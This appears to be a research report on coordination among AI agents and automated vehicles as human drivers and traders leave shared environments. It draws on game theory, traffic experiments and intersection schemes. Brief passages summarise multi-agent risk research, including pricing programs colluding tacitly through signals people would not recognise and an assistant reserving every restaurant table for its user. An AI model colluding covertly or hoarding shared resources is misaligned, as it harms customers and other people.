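# Coordination among AI agents when humans are removed from shared environments

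## Shared spaces and the work people do in them

AI agents that choose their own actions have to coordinate them with the actions of others. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem for decades in game theory and multi-agent systems research. It has become practical now that driverless taxis meet in traffic, trading programs trade with each other, and software assistants book and buy on people's behalf. People used to do much of the coordinating in these settings, mostly without noticing, and little of what they did is written in any rulebook.

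Two drivers who meet on a country lane wide enough for one car usually get past each other within a minute. By local custom, whoever is nearer to a passing place backs up. Each driver also watches whether the other has started to reverse or is refusing to move. One of them gives way, even though staying put might have worked. If both live nearby, they remember who gave way last week. When a tractor has come up behind and the custom no longer helps, they improvise, and one of them folds in the mirrors or gets out to wave the other car past.

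The lane is a *shared environment*, a space or system in which the result of one participant's action depends on what the others do. Markets are also shared environments, as are network links, where one sender's traffic slows everybody else's. In this report, an *agent* is a machine or program, not a person, that chooses its own actions. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, such as a taxi company or an investor. *Mixed autonomy* means that people and machines both act in the environment, as on most roads with driverless cars. The *machine share* is the automated fraction of the participants or of the activity.

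The lane example also helps distinguish conventions, norms and signals, which are easy to confuse. When the cars squeeze past each other at the passing place, both keep to the left in some countries and to the right in others. This is a *convention*, one of several workable patterns, which each driver follows because the others do. Nobody gains by breaking it alone. The expectation that the driver nearer the passing place will reverse is a *norm*, a shared expectation that restrains people even when they would gain by breaking it. A driver could often save half a minute by refusing to reverse. A flash of the headlights is a *signal*, an action or message from which others infer what a driver will do. It doesn't oblige anyone to act, and its meaning depends on a separate convention. In some places a flash means "come through" and in others "I am coming through".

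Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) express this kind of restraint as a penalty in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*. An agent pursues J − αH, where J is what it would pursue if left alone, H measures how much of a shared resource it hoards, and α sets the severity of the penalty. On the lane, H might be the number of seconds one driver holds up the other. The formula doesn't specify who measures H or who enforces the penalty. People do both by honking, scowling and gossiping. These deter a machine only if an engineer has written a penalty for them into its objective or somebody can penalize its principal.

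### Choosing a side of the road

Choosing which side of the road to drive on is the standard example of a *pure coordination game*, in which all participants rank the outcomes the same way. In each cell of the table below, the first number is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's. Passing safely is worth 1 and colliding is worth 0.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
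| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no participant can gain by changing alone. If both drivers keep left, one who switches to the right will collide with the other, so left-left is an equilibrium. Right-right is another, and equally good. A driver therefore cannot work out which side to take from the payoff table alone, and needs some other fact, such as which side everybody took yesterday.

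Such facts matter so much because even a slight tendency toward one side gives every driver a reason to choose that side. Suppose A thinks B will keep right with probability p. Keeping right is worth p to A and keeping left is worth 1 − p, so A should keep right whenever p exceeds one half. There is a third equilibrium, in which both drivers choose a side at random with equal odds and collide half the time, but the smallest bias toward either side upsets it.

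Li and colleagues use the equation dP/dt = −γ(P − P\*) to describe how a protocol, a rule for how agents interact, settles over time. The protocol P moves towards an equilibrium P\*, and γ sets the speed. This works when there is only one equilibrium. Driving has two good ones, keeping left and keeping right, and where a population ends up depends on where it began. Two populations that began in different places could therefore settle on different sides, which is a problem if they then have to share a street.

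Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, staged such a meeting. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American practice of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. A third model described pictures of road scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the special training. Because the experimenters built in the conflict, the result doesn't estimate how often real systems would clash, but it does show that two agents can each follow a good rule and still block an ambulance. The models without special training presumably failed less often because two copies of one model tend to make the same guess. This gives them a shared convention with little effort, though it has drawbacks of its own.

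The narrow lane is a different sort of game. Both drivers would rather get through than sit there, but each wants the other to reverse. Situations that combine common and opposed interests are *mixed-motive*, and the game of chicken is the best-known version of this standoff. Hammond and colleagues count interests as purely common only when agents have identical preferences over outcomes. Matching aims are not enough, since two runners who both want the only medal have opposed interests.

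By that test, hardly any two people share an interest completely, but an engineer can give two machines exactly the same goal. Hammond and colleagues count two autonomous vehicles on one road as close enough to a common interest, because a collision would harm each of them far more than a risky overtaking could help. That seems right at high speed, but it is less convincing on the lane, where a crash is unlikely and the only thing at stake is which vehicle loses half a minute.

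Communication also works differently in the two cases. When agents have identical preferences, one can announce its move and the rest can follow, since no one gains by lying or by ignoring the announcement. A driver on the lane who says "I can't reverse" may be bluffing, and the other driver has to judge whether it's true.

### Three stages of removal

People rarely leave a shared environment all at once. They may stop operating the machines but still *supervise* them, or stop watching but remain *on call*. They may also be *absent*, taking no part while the machines act, though people still wrote the software and will repair it.

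Driver-assistance software in private cars normally runs under human supervision. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 investigation of seven American driverless-vehicle companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" still requires constant human supervision. One of the seven companies, Motional, typically ran its cars with a person on board. A person in the car can still make eye contact with another driver or wave someone through, if they are paying attention.

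Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, keeps remote assistants on call. In February 2026 about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one assistant for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. The assistants answer requests for information from the driving software, which can use or reject their answers, but they do not continuously watch any car or group of cars. People can therefore still improvise, but only when the software sends a request. It may do so when a robotaxi cannot get past another robotaxi, but it has no reason to if it has misread a situation without registering any doubt.

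How much these people do is hard to judge from outside because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff step in. The cars are close to running alone if staff help each one once a month, but "on call" understates the staff's role if they help on every trip. The job also varies by company. Tesla told the senator that its remote operators can take over a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, whereas remote staff at most of the companies give guidance and leave steering and braking to the software.

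Routers forward internet traffic without a person approving each packet. They exchange messages about which destinations they can reach, build tables from those messages and use the tables to pass packets along. Engineers set the policies and intervene when something breaks. Social networks where officially only software agents may post are a newer case, but the people who set up the agents can still tell them what to write. Automated warehouses are similar, but a single operator usually controls the whole floor, which removes most of the difficulty of coordination.

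Financial trading does not fit neatly into any of these stages. EU law counts trading as algorithmic when a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order "with limited or no human intervention", as quoted in the law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. People supervise over a trading day by setting limits, and they can switch a program off, but nobody can react within a thousandth of a second. Regulators therefore emphasise software checks that run before an order leaves the firm. These pre-trade controls do one of the things clerks used to do when they hesitated over an order. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, issued guidance on them in early 2026, after national supervisors had diverged in applying the rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026).

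### How large the machine share is

Published figures for the share of activity carried out by machines are patchy, and many measure a related quantity instead. India has some of the more direct figures. Algorithms accounted for nearly 70% of futures and options trades on its National Stock Exchange in the financial year to March 2025, according to the exchange's data in NiftyTrader's *Algos Take Over*. In ordinary share trading, they made 54% of trades that year and 57% in April 2025. Their share on the rival exchange, BSE, was around 40% of volume, according to Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump*. Professional firms with fast connections account for most of the growth, and adoption by small investors is still in single digits.

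A second Indian series tracks trading by brokers' dealers, who take customers' orders by telephone. *On the way out?* (Mampatta, 2026) reports that the systems these dealers operate fell from over 60% of share turnover in the year to March 2015 to about 25.1% in the year to March 2026. Some of that business went to algorithms and some to customers who place their own orders, so the fall cannot be read as a rise in the machine share.

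The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, surveys the currency market, the world's biggest, every three years. Its *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025) puts turnover that month at $9.6 trillion a day. *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025), also from BIS, reports that 59% of trading was electronic, virtually unchanged since the previous survey. That share includes trades that a person makes by clicking on a price, so 59% is better read as an upper limit on automated execution. People still deal by voice when they want to place a large order without moving the price, or need terms that no standard contract offers. The removal of people from this market seems to have stalled for now at the trades that need discretion.

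Driverless cars are a small but fast-growing share of road traffic. Waymo had 27% of San Francisco's ride-hailing market by mid-2025, according to figures from the data firm YipitData in The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025), but its share of all cars on the street is far lower. Across California, driverless taxis carried passengers for nearly five million miles a month by September 2025, though Our World in Data still put them at only a fraction of the state's taxi trips. Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026).

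Meetings between two machines grow faster than the machine share of participants. If machines were a share m of participants and meetings were random, m² of all meetings would be between two machines. That is one meeting in 400 when m is 5%, one in four at 50%, and about half at 70%. Real meetings are not random. Robotaxis gather at the same stations and depots, so they meet each other well before their citywide share would suggest. One car park can have many robotaxis even when almost all the drivers on its street are human.

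### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of AI agents by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objectives.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share an objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it, as with the blocked ambulance. One cause is incompatible conventions. Another is that agents that learn from experience may be unable to tell whose action produced a good or bad result. Agents can also have too little time to exchange messages.

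*Conflict*, in a broader sense than the everyday one, covers any mixed-motive situation whose outcome is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one party could have done better without making another worse off. Two cars stuck nose to nose are in conflict in this sense because both would gain if either reversed. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The assistant serves its principal faithfully, but if everyone has one, nobody can book a table. Making each agent loyal to its own principal does not help when the principals' interests diverge.

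*Collusion* is cooperation that should not happen. For example, sellers should compete, and customers pay more if the sellers' pricing programs keep prices high together. The usual legal concepts fit such cases poorly. It is hard to attribute intent to a simple trading program. Collusion is explicit when the parties communicate, and *tacit* when prices or trades suppress competition without any agreement, but this distinction blurs when programs can convey information in ways that people would not recognise as communication.

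The distinction matters when choosing remedies, because a better communication channel between agents should reduce miscoordination but could also make collusion easier. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination, which occurs even when agents want the same thing, to decline as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. They think more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse.

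Some failures fall outside the scheme because they have little to do with objectives. If every car in a fleet stops at once because they all run the same faulty software, the cars have not miscoordinated, fought or colluded. Hammond and colleagues classify these correlated failures under network effects, a risk factor that arises from how similar the agents are and how they are connected.

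## Roads shared by people and machines

Traffic may become easier to coordinate as people stop driving. Software follows rules that its engineers can look up, which makes it easier to predict than a tired commuter. Cars with radios can announce that they are about to brake, so the car behind can respond before the brake lights come on. Two machines can also have the same controller, or at least the same interest, which two strangers on the road rarely do. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which every vehicle drives itself and all are in contact. A central system can then decide for all of them, which leaves "essentially one agent".

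Several experiments test parts of this argument. Cruise control follows fixed rules, but it normally gets no messages from other cars and has no common controller. A research fleet in Tennessee had a common controller but made up only a few percent of the traffic. The argument also leaves out the period in which people and machines drive side by side, when automation may change how people treat each other.

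### Taking turns on a narrow road

Shirado and colleagues studied that change with robot cars 65 millimetres long. They recruited 300 people online and put them in pairs. Each person drove a car over the internet, watching the road through a camera on the car. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road in a model landscape, so at least one had to pull off to let the other by. A car off the road lost 75% of its speed. Each driver's bonus started at $1.50 every round and shrank by the second. A driver who crashed or took more than 30 seconds got no bonus. Each pair played ten rounds.

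This is the game of chicken, like the standoff on the country lane. Let b be the value of a clear run and c the cost of pulling over. If b is 10 and c is 4, driver A's payoffs are:

| | B goes straight | B pulls over |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes straight** | 0 (7 with automatic steering) | 10 |
| **A pulls over** | 6 | 6 |

Under manual control, A should go straight if B pulls over and pull over if B goes straight. If both pull over every time, each gets 6 a round. If they take turns, each gets 10 in one round and 6 in the next, for an average of 8.

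Automatic steering changes only the cell of the payoff table where both drivers go straight. They no longer crash, because the software swerves both cars off the road when they get too close. Each driver gets b − c\*, where c\* is the loss from the automatic swerve. If b is 10 and c\* is 3, each gets 7. Driver A now does better by going straight whatever driver B does.

Turn-taking would still give each driver 8 on average, but automatic steering makes it harder to sustain. A manual driver who goes straight out of turn crashes, so once a pair has the habit, the risk of crashing is mostly enough to maintain it. With automatic steering, the same move gives the driver 7 instead of 6, so turn-taking needs a norm in the full sense, one that keeps drivers from taking a gain.

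Shirado and colleagues call this second game a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it doesn't quite fit the textbook version. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Here, both drivers pulling over yields 6 and both going straight yields 7, so mutual "cooperation" is the worse outcome. Only taking turns beats both going straight, and only if c\* is more than half of c, because taking turns averages b − c/2.

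The experiment had four kinds of assistance. Manual drivers got only a warning when they came close to an obstacle. Automatic braking added a single stop at a fixed distance. Automatic steering added the last-moment swerve, and some pairs had both systems. Half the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which the other driver saw only when the cars faced each other. Each of the eight combinations had 15 pairs. The table gives the percentage of rounds that were part of a turn-taking sequence.

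| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking left drivers to decide whether to give way but gave them more time to do so. Even without messages, one driver gave way to the other in 48.6% of rounds, up from 34.6% under manual control. With automatic steering, the figure fell to 4.7%. Drivers sped up and headed straight for each other, so anyone who pulled over usually did so too late for the other driver to benefit. These drivers also had less reason to talk, and sent a message 15.3% of the time, compared with 42.3% for manual drivers. Their messages often came after the cars had passed.

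The results for pairs with both systems are the most puzzling. Their cars first braked and then swerved at low speed, so the automatic swerve left drivers with less than pulling over by hand. If c\* is 5, for example, both drivers get 5 by going straight, which is less than the 6 from pulling over, and the game is chicken again without the crash. These pairs stood to gain from taking turns, yet messages did not help them. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people who cannot crash head-on stop seeing the other driver's problem as their own. That may be right, but the samples are small. With 150 rounds in each combination, a single pair that takes turns in every round adds 6.7 percentage points.

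Although drivers with automatic steering lost the norm, they earned more than manual drivers among pairs with messages ($0.654 a round compared with $0.558). They also earned more than the pairs in other conditions who had learned to take turns. Judging by the payoff table, the automatic swerve seems to have cost less than half as much as pulling over by hand, which left no room for turn-taking to raise earnings, although the drivers' higher speed may also explain the result. Drivers with automatic steering also crashed less often. Earning more did not make drivers think better of each other, and whatever they earned, people were more satisfied with a partner who had given way.

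A clearer harm appeared when the assistance ended. In 15 further pairs, the experimenters switched automatic steering off after the fifth round and told both drivers. The drivers did not start giving way significantly more often, and they did not slow down or send more messages. Head-on crashes were possible again, but the drivers lacked the habit that helps people avoid them. Data from 15 pairs over five rounds cannot show how long this lasts. Another 15 pairs got automatic steering halfway through, and they dropped their old habits almost at once.

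*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 120 pairs of people, who drove either physical robot cars or virtual ones. Realistic surroundings led people to communicate and reciprocate more. But when the realistic setting came with automatic steering, the pull towards self-interest outweighed the effect of realism.

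Both drivers in the 2023 experiment always had the same equipment, and they met ten times in a row. City drivers rarely meet the same stranger twice, and the game between a person and a robotaxi is asymmetric. If the person knows that the robotaxi will always yield, the person's best choice in the payoff table is to go straight and collect 10 every time. A cautious machine may therefore weaken the habit of giving way, even among people whose own cars have no automation.

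### How a traffic wave grows

Drivers in a queue have less to negotiate, since nobody has to give way, but they can still cause a jam even when nothing blocks the road. One driver slows slightly. The driver behind notices a moment later, finds the gap too short and brakes a little harder, and the next driver brakes harder still, until somebody stops. Cars leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam travels backwards along the road as a *stop-and-go wave*.

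A line of vehicles is *string stable* if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car, and *string unstable* if it can grow. If each car amplifies a change in speed by 10%, a slowdown of 2 km/h grows to about 13 km/h twenty cars back (2 × 1.1²⁰). If each car damps the change by 10%, the slowdown shrinks to about 0.24 km/h over the same distance.

Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front, could do either. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, represent it with this equation:

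acceleration = k₁(s − η − Tv) + k₂(u − v)

Here s is the gap to the car in front, v is the car's own speed and u is the speed of the car in front. The desired gap is η metres at a standstill, plus T seconds of travel. The first term corrects the gap and the second matches the speed, while k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds to each. The full model also includes a sensor delay. Without the delay, disturbances of every frequency fail to grow when

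k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

Gunter and colleagues give an unstable example in which T is 1.5 seconds and k₁ and k₂ are both 0.2. The left side is then 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, well below 2. Either lengthening the time gap to about 2.3 seconds or raising k₂ to about 0.52 would bring it to 2. A delay makes stability harder to achieve. In general, a car calms the traffic behind it by keeping a longer gap or by responding more strongly to speed differences.

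The researchers then tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles of driving. They fitted the equation to each car's behaviour and found all seven string unstable. To check the result on the road, they lined up seven identical cars behind a leader. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, the slowdown grew by about 23% per car, reaching 25 mph at the end of the line, where the last car's cruise control switched itself off.

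Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, fitted a similar model to a 2015 luxury electric car. The fitted model was also string unstable, but in simulation a moderately long line of these cars still damped some disturbances.

These results count against the idea that known rules are enough. An engineer with the source code could have predicted what each of the seven identical cars would do, but the wave still grew because each car's rule dealt only with its own gap. Known rules are easier to fix, since a manufacturer can change k₂ across a whole model range, which nobody can do with human drivers. But the manufacturer needs a reason to make the change, because much of the benefit goes to the drivers behind its customers.

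### One steady car among twenty

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tried to smooth stop-and-go traffic among human drivers using one automated car. They put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around. The track had no junctions, lane changes or bottlenecks, so any wave had to come from the driving itself. They told the drivers to act as if they were in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, which kept them from smoothing the wave themselves. In the first run, a wave appeared after 79 seconds.

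The controlled car then tried to hold a steady speed close to the average of the traffic. It let the gap ahead widen when the car in front sped up and shrink when that car braked. If the gap was not closing, the software held the chosen speed as long as the gap was more than 6 metres, and commanded a stop at 4.5 metres. These thresholds rose when the car was catching up fast.

An outside observer chose the car's speed. At 6.5 metres per second the wave weakened, and at 7.5 it almost vanished. At 8 the car was going faster than the traffic could sustain, so it had to keep braking, and the wave began to return. The wave came back again after a human driver took over.

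In the second run, a trained person did the same job by watching the speedometer. In the third, the software calculated the speed itself by averaging the car's speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. The table compares each run's traffic when the wave first appeared with its traffic during the best period under control.

| Who controlled the car | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
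|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a speed from the observer | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| Trained person, with a speed from the observer | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| Software, with its own estimate | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

Choosing the best period makes every row look better, and each row comes from a single run. Even so, the second row counts against crediting the improvement to the absence of people. A person who accepts a gap in front can also calm the traffic, and in this test did about as well as the software that had to find its own speed. The software's advantage is that it can drive this way every morning, while a person may get bored or give in to the urge to close the gap.

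### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

An open motorway is harder because drivers can change lanes and nobody has told them what to do. In November 2022, a group of American universities working with Nissan put 100 specially equipped cars into the morning rush on Interstate 24 near Nashville (Vanderbilt University, *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*). The project aimed to make motorway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient (*Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data*, 2025).

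*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes cars that shared a central controller. This program combined live traffic data with reports from the cars and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. Software in the car turned the target into acceleration and braking. A car could therefore slow down for a jam that its own sensors could not detect. The cars did not need to tell each other their intentions, and people stayed at the wheel.

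In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) followed one of the hundred automated cars, a Toyota RAV4, through a single wave. The organisers had expected automated cars to make up 1% to 3% of the traffic, or one for every 30 to 100 human drivers. The researchers used 276 roadside cameras to compare the cars ahead of the Toyota with those behind it. The variance of speed, a measure of how unevenly the cars were moving, was 52% lower over the 400 metres behind than over the 1,400 metres ahead. Over 1,000 metres behind, it was 22% lower than ahead, and over 1,400 metres it was 5% higher.

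The oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the controlled car, which suggests roughly how many such cars a motorway would need. If a car in slow traffic takes up 20 metres of lane, 600 metres hold 30 cars, so about one car in 30, or 3%, would have to be controlled to keep a whole lane smooth. This assumes that the controlled cars are evenly spaced and that the effect is as strong in other waves as it was in this one.

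The Toyota's radar also sometimes lost the car in front on hills and bends, a problem that a human driver would hardly notice. If the software kept using the last speed it had measured, the Toyota could keep driving too slowly and leave a gap so long that the radar never found the other car again. Hayat and colleagues fixed this by having the software gradually increase its estimate of the gap, so that the car sped up until the radar had something to detect. A radio message from the car ahead would have solved the problem more directly, but most of the surrounding cars had no way to send one.

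*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) lists a 12–16% cut in carbon dioxide emissions from the test. It attributes the figure to *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024), which describes the controllers that learned by trial and error in simulation before going on the road. The emissions model used by Ji and colleagues treats saving carbon dioxide as the same as saving fuel, so the figure is above the project's 10% goal if the two measures are comparable.

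Ji and colleagues also estimated how much smoothing could cut carbon dioxide emissions on an ordinary working day. They reconstructed more than 500,000 car journeys from nine weeks of camera data on the same road. They then calculated a smoother version of each journey that covered the same distance in the same time and never fell more than 0.1 miles (about 160 metres) behind the original. The smoother journeys produced between 9.8% and 14.1% less carbon dioxide on average, depending on the lane. The reduction was above 10% on most days but only 2.5% on a day when an accident closed several lanes, since no reasonable gap can absorb a long standstill. These reductions are well below the ring-road result, and Ji and colleagues point out that waves on the ring were about ten times as closely packed as on real motorways.

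Each calculation covers the car that does the smoothing, so its owner would save the fuel. That gives commercial fleets some reason to drive this way even if they aren't trying to benefit the public. Lorries would save the most fuel, roughly 26% to 32%.

The gap is the weak point because other drivers move into it and impatient drivers behind start to tailgate. Both happened in earlier field experiments. Smaller gaps still help, and Ji and colleagues estimate savings of 6–11% with an allowance of only 32 metres.

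Removing human drivers could help a car that smooths traffic by leaving a gap ahead, because it would lose almost nothing by keeping the gap if no other car ever cut in. But a rival company's robotaxi has the same reason to take the space as a human driver, because its passenger also wants to arrive sooner. Known rules and radio messages don't remove that conflict. The companies would need a common controller or an enforced norm against cutting in.

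### Junctions without traffic lights

The case for removing people is strongest at a junction. Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, designed the best-known scheme in the 2000s. It replaces the traffic light with a computer that takes reservations, and no car may enter without one. An approaching car sends a message with its expected arrival time, speed and direction. The computer divides the junction into small tiles and simulates the car's path across them. If no other car has reserved any of those tiles for the same moment, the computer confirms the reservation. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends another.

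Cars from all directions can then pass between each other with little or no stopping, at distances that would frighten a human driver. The design meets every condition in the argument for removal, since the cars follow a known rule, transmit their planned movements and are directed by one controller. They don't need a common interest, because the controller normally grants requests in the order they arrive, though other designs auction the slots. Robotaxis that meet facing each other on a side street have no controller to decide which goes first.

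Human drivers disrupt the scheme because they cannot make precise reservations or keep them. Dresner and Stone proposed keeping a traffic light for human drivers and letting automated cars cross on red when they have a reservation. But a green light for even one human driver blocks every path that driver might take. Guni Sharon and Peter Stone report in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections* (2017) that reservations improve little on ordinary signals until at least 90% of vehicles are autonomous.

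The gain comes so late partly because the cars meeting at a junction are unlikely to all be automated until nearly every car on the road is. If eight cars approach at about the same time and a fraction m of all cars are automated, the chance that all eight are automated is m⁸, which is 0.4% when m is one half and only 43% when m is 90%. By contrast, a single automated car can smooth a motorway wave without the cooperation of the others.

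Sharon and Stone's version can start earlier, while few cars are autonomous. Roadside sensors detect where the human drivers are, so the computer does not have to keep paths clear for drivers who aren't there. In simulation, this reduced delays for autonomous cars when they made up just 1% of traffic. The owners of autonomous cars benefit first, which may speed up adoption but could make the system unpopular with drivers waiting at red lights.

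Other work on coordinated driving also shows large gains, mostly in settings that leave people out. In *On the Traffic Impacts of Optimally Controlled Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Zhao, Malikopoulos and Rios-Torres (2019) coordinated the cars in a road network with a decentralised control scheme, in which no single computer runs every car. The network had "radically improved roadway capacity" compared with human-driven traffic.

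*A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) tested an Audi A3 at a Michigan test track, on a course with a ramp, a reduced-speed zone and a roundabout. Under automatic speed control, the car finished 17% sooner than with a human driver and was 20% more fuel-efficient, largely because it did not have to stop and start again.

City streets are less predictable than test tracks. Equipment fails, as it did in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when Waymo cars stalled at dead traffic lights. Pedestrians and cyclists also do not send reservation requests, so even if every car in a city centre drove itself, the computer managing a junction would have to leave gaps in the traffic for them to cross.

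## How machines settle on a common convention

Most places where machines meet have no computer to assign reservations. Two robotaxis from rival companies can still pass each other on a side street if both follow the same convention. Designers may have specified that convention in advance, or the machines may have learned it through repeated encounters or from their training data.

### Lewis's conventions and Schelling's focal points

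The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of convention in *Convention* (1969). A convention is a regularity in a group's behavior that meets certain further conditions. Eating, sleeping and breathing are regularities but not conventions, as Michael Rescorla notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Lewis requires that members of the group conform, expect each other to conform, and prefer to conform as long as the others do. A different regularity must also have been able to serve the same purpose. All this must be *common knowledge*, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Lewis was the first to give that idea a full philosophical analysis, according to the encyclopedia's entry *Common Knowledge*.

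A simple program meets only some of these conditions. A car whose fixed software keeps it on the left does conform, and keeping right would have worked as well. But the car has no expectations about other drivers, and it would stay on the left even if everyone else in the country switched to the right. The expectations and the preference belong to its engineers, who would quickly update the software. A convention among simple programs is therefore partly a convention among the people who make them. Programs that learn come closer to Lewis's account, because their estimates of which actions work best will change when the others change their behaviour. Common knowledge is harder to achieve. Engineers who have all read the same published standard have something close to it, while companies that keep their driving rules secret do not.

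Lewis took the theory of pure coordination games from the economist Thomas Schelling, according to *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked how people coordinate when they have no convention and cannot talk. In one informal test, people had to name heads or tails, and would win only if they matched an unseen partner. Of 42 people, 36 said heads. The payoffs don't favour heads, but people usually say "heads" before "tails", and each person could guess that the others would think of this order too. An option that stands out in this way is a *focal point*.

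Focal points depend on a shared sense of what stands out. A program given only a payoff table lacks that sense, but a language model learns many associations from human writing, and copies of the same model will tend to share them. It is less clear whether models from different companies share enough associations to coordinate this way.

### Rules written in advance

In the early 1990s the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that designers give agents *social laws*, restrictions that bind every agent from the start. A useful law prevents collisions but still lets each agent reach its goals, whatever the others do within the law. In one of their examples, the law sends all the robots on a square grid around a single circuit that passes through every cell. They never collide because they all move in the same direction at the same pace, but they may have to take long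 detours. On a ten-by-ten grid, a robot has to make 99 moves to reach the cell just behind it.

Agents with a social law don't need to learn or negotiate, but a designer has to foresee the situations the law will cover, and the agents have to obey it. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) relaxed both requirements in simulated traffic. Their system detects situations in which cars collide, generates several candidate rules for each one and gives different rules to different cars. Rules with above-average payoffs then spread through the population.

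Suppose two cars reach a junction, one from the left and one from the right. In the example that Morales and colleagues give, a car earns 1 if it goes while the other stops, 0.7 if it stops, and 0 if both go. The four candidate rules are never to give way, always to give way, to give way to the right, and to give way to the left. If nearly everybody gives way to the right, a car earns 0.7 when it comes from the left and 1 when it comes from the right, or 0.85 on average. A car that breaks the pattern does worse:

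| Rule of the odd car out | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always give way | 0.7 |
| Never give way | 0.5 |
| Give way to the left | 0.35 |

Once most cars give way to the right, the rule holds without enforcement. The same is true of giving way to the left, so the two rules are alternative conventions in David Lewis's sense. The designer's role is reduced to a system that can watch every car and hand out rules, and rival companies would have to agree to share one.

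### Rules learned at a simulated junction

*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) simulated a crossing of two roads without a central observer. Each car could see only the cells to its left, in front and to its right. When two cars were about to enter the same cell, each chose to go or to stop. A car gained 5 points if it went while the other stopped, and each car lost 6 if they collided. A car that stopped lost more points the longer it had already waited, up to 6.

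Each car kept an estimate of how well each choice paid, and updated it after every encounter:

new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × latest score

The cars chose mostly at random at first and relied more on their estimates as they gained experience. They also passed their estimates to new cars travelling in the same direction, so the population could keep learning even though individual cars came and went.

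When both roads were equally busy, the north–south cars learned to go and the east–west cars to stop in 508 of 1,000 runs, and they learned the reverse in the other 492. When the north–south road had 30% more traffic, the east–west cars learned to stop, which keeps the average delay lower than the opposite rule would. Waiting probably contributed, since queues build faster on the busier road and long waits make stopping less attractive. When the researchers then made the east–west road the busier one, the cars switched to the opposite rule. A rule fixed in advance would have kept delaying cars on the busier road. Learning the first rule had taken about 25,000 time steps, but replacing it took only about 6,000.

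This flexibility required the cars to crash into each other as they learned. Collisions fell sharply only after about 20,000 steps, so real cars could learn this way only in a simulator. Simulators bring back the original problem, because if two companies each train a fleet on equally busy roads, the even split between the two rules means the fleets have about a 50% chance of learning opposite ones. Each fleet would pass its own company's tests, and the conflict would appear only when the fleets met.

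### The naming game

At the junction, traffic could tip the balance towards one rule. Researchers use the *naming game* to study how a population agrees when nothing favours any option. The agents have to settle on a name for an object, and each starts with an empty list of words. Every round goes as follows:

1. Two agents meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker says a word chosen at random from its own list, or invents one if the list is empty.
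3. If the hearer already has that word, both agents delete all their other words.
4. If the hearer doesn't have it, the hearer adds it to its list.

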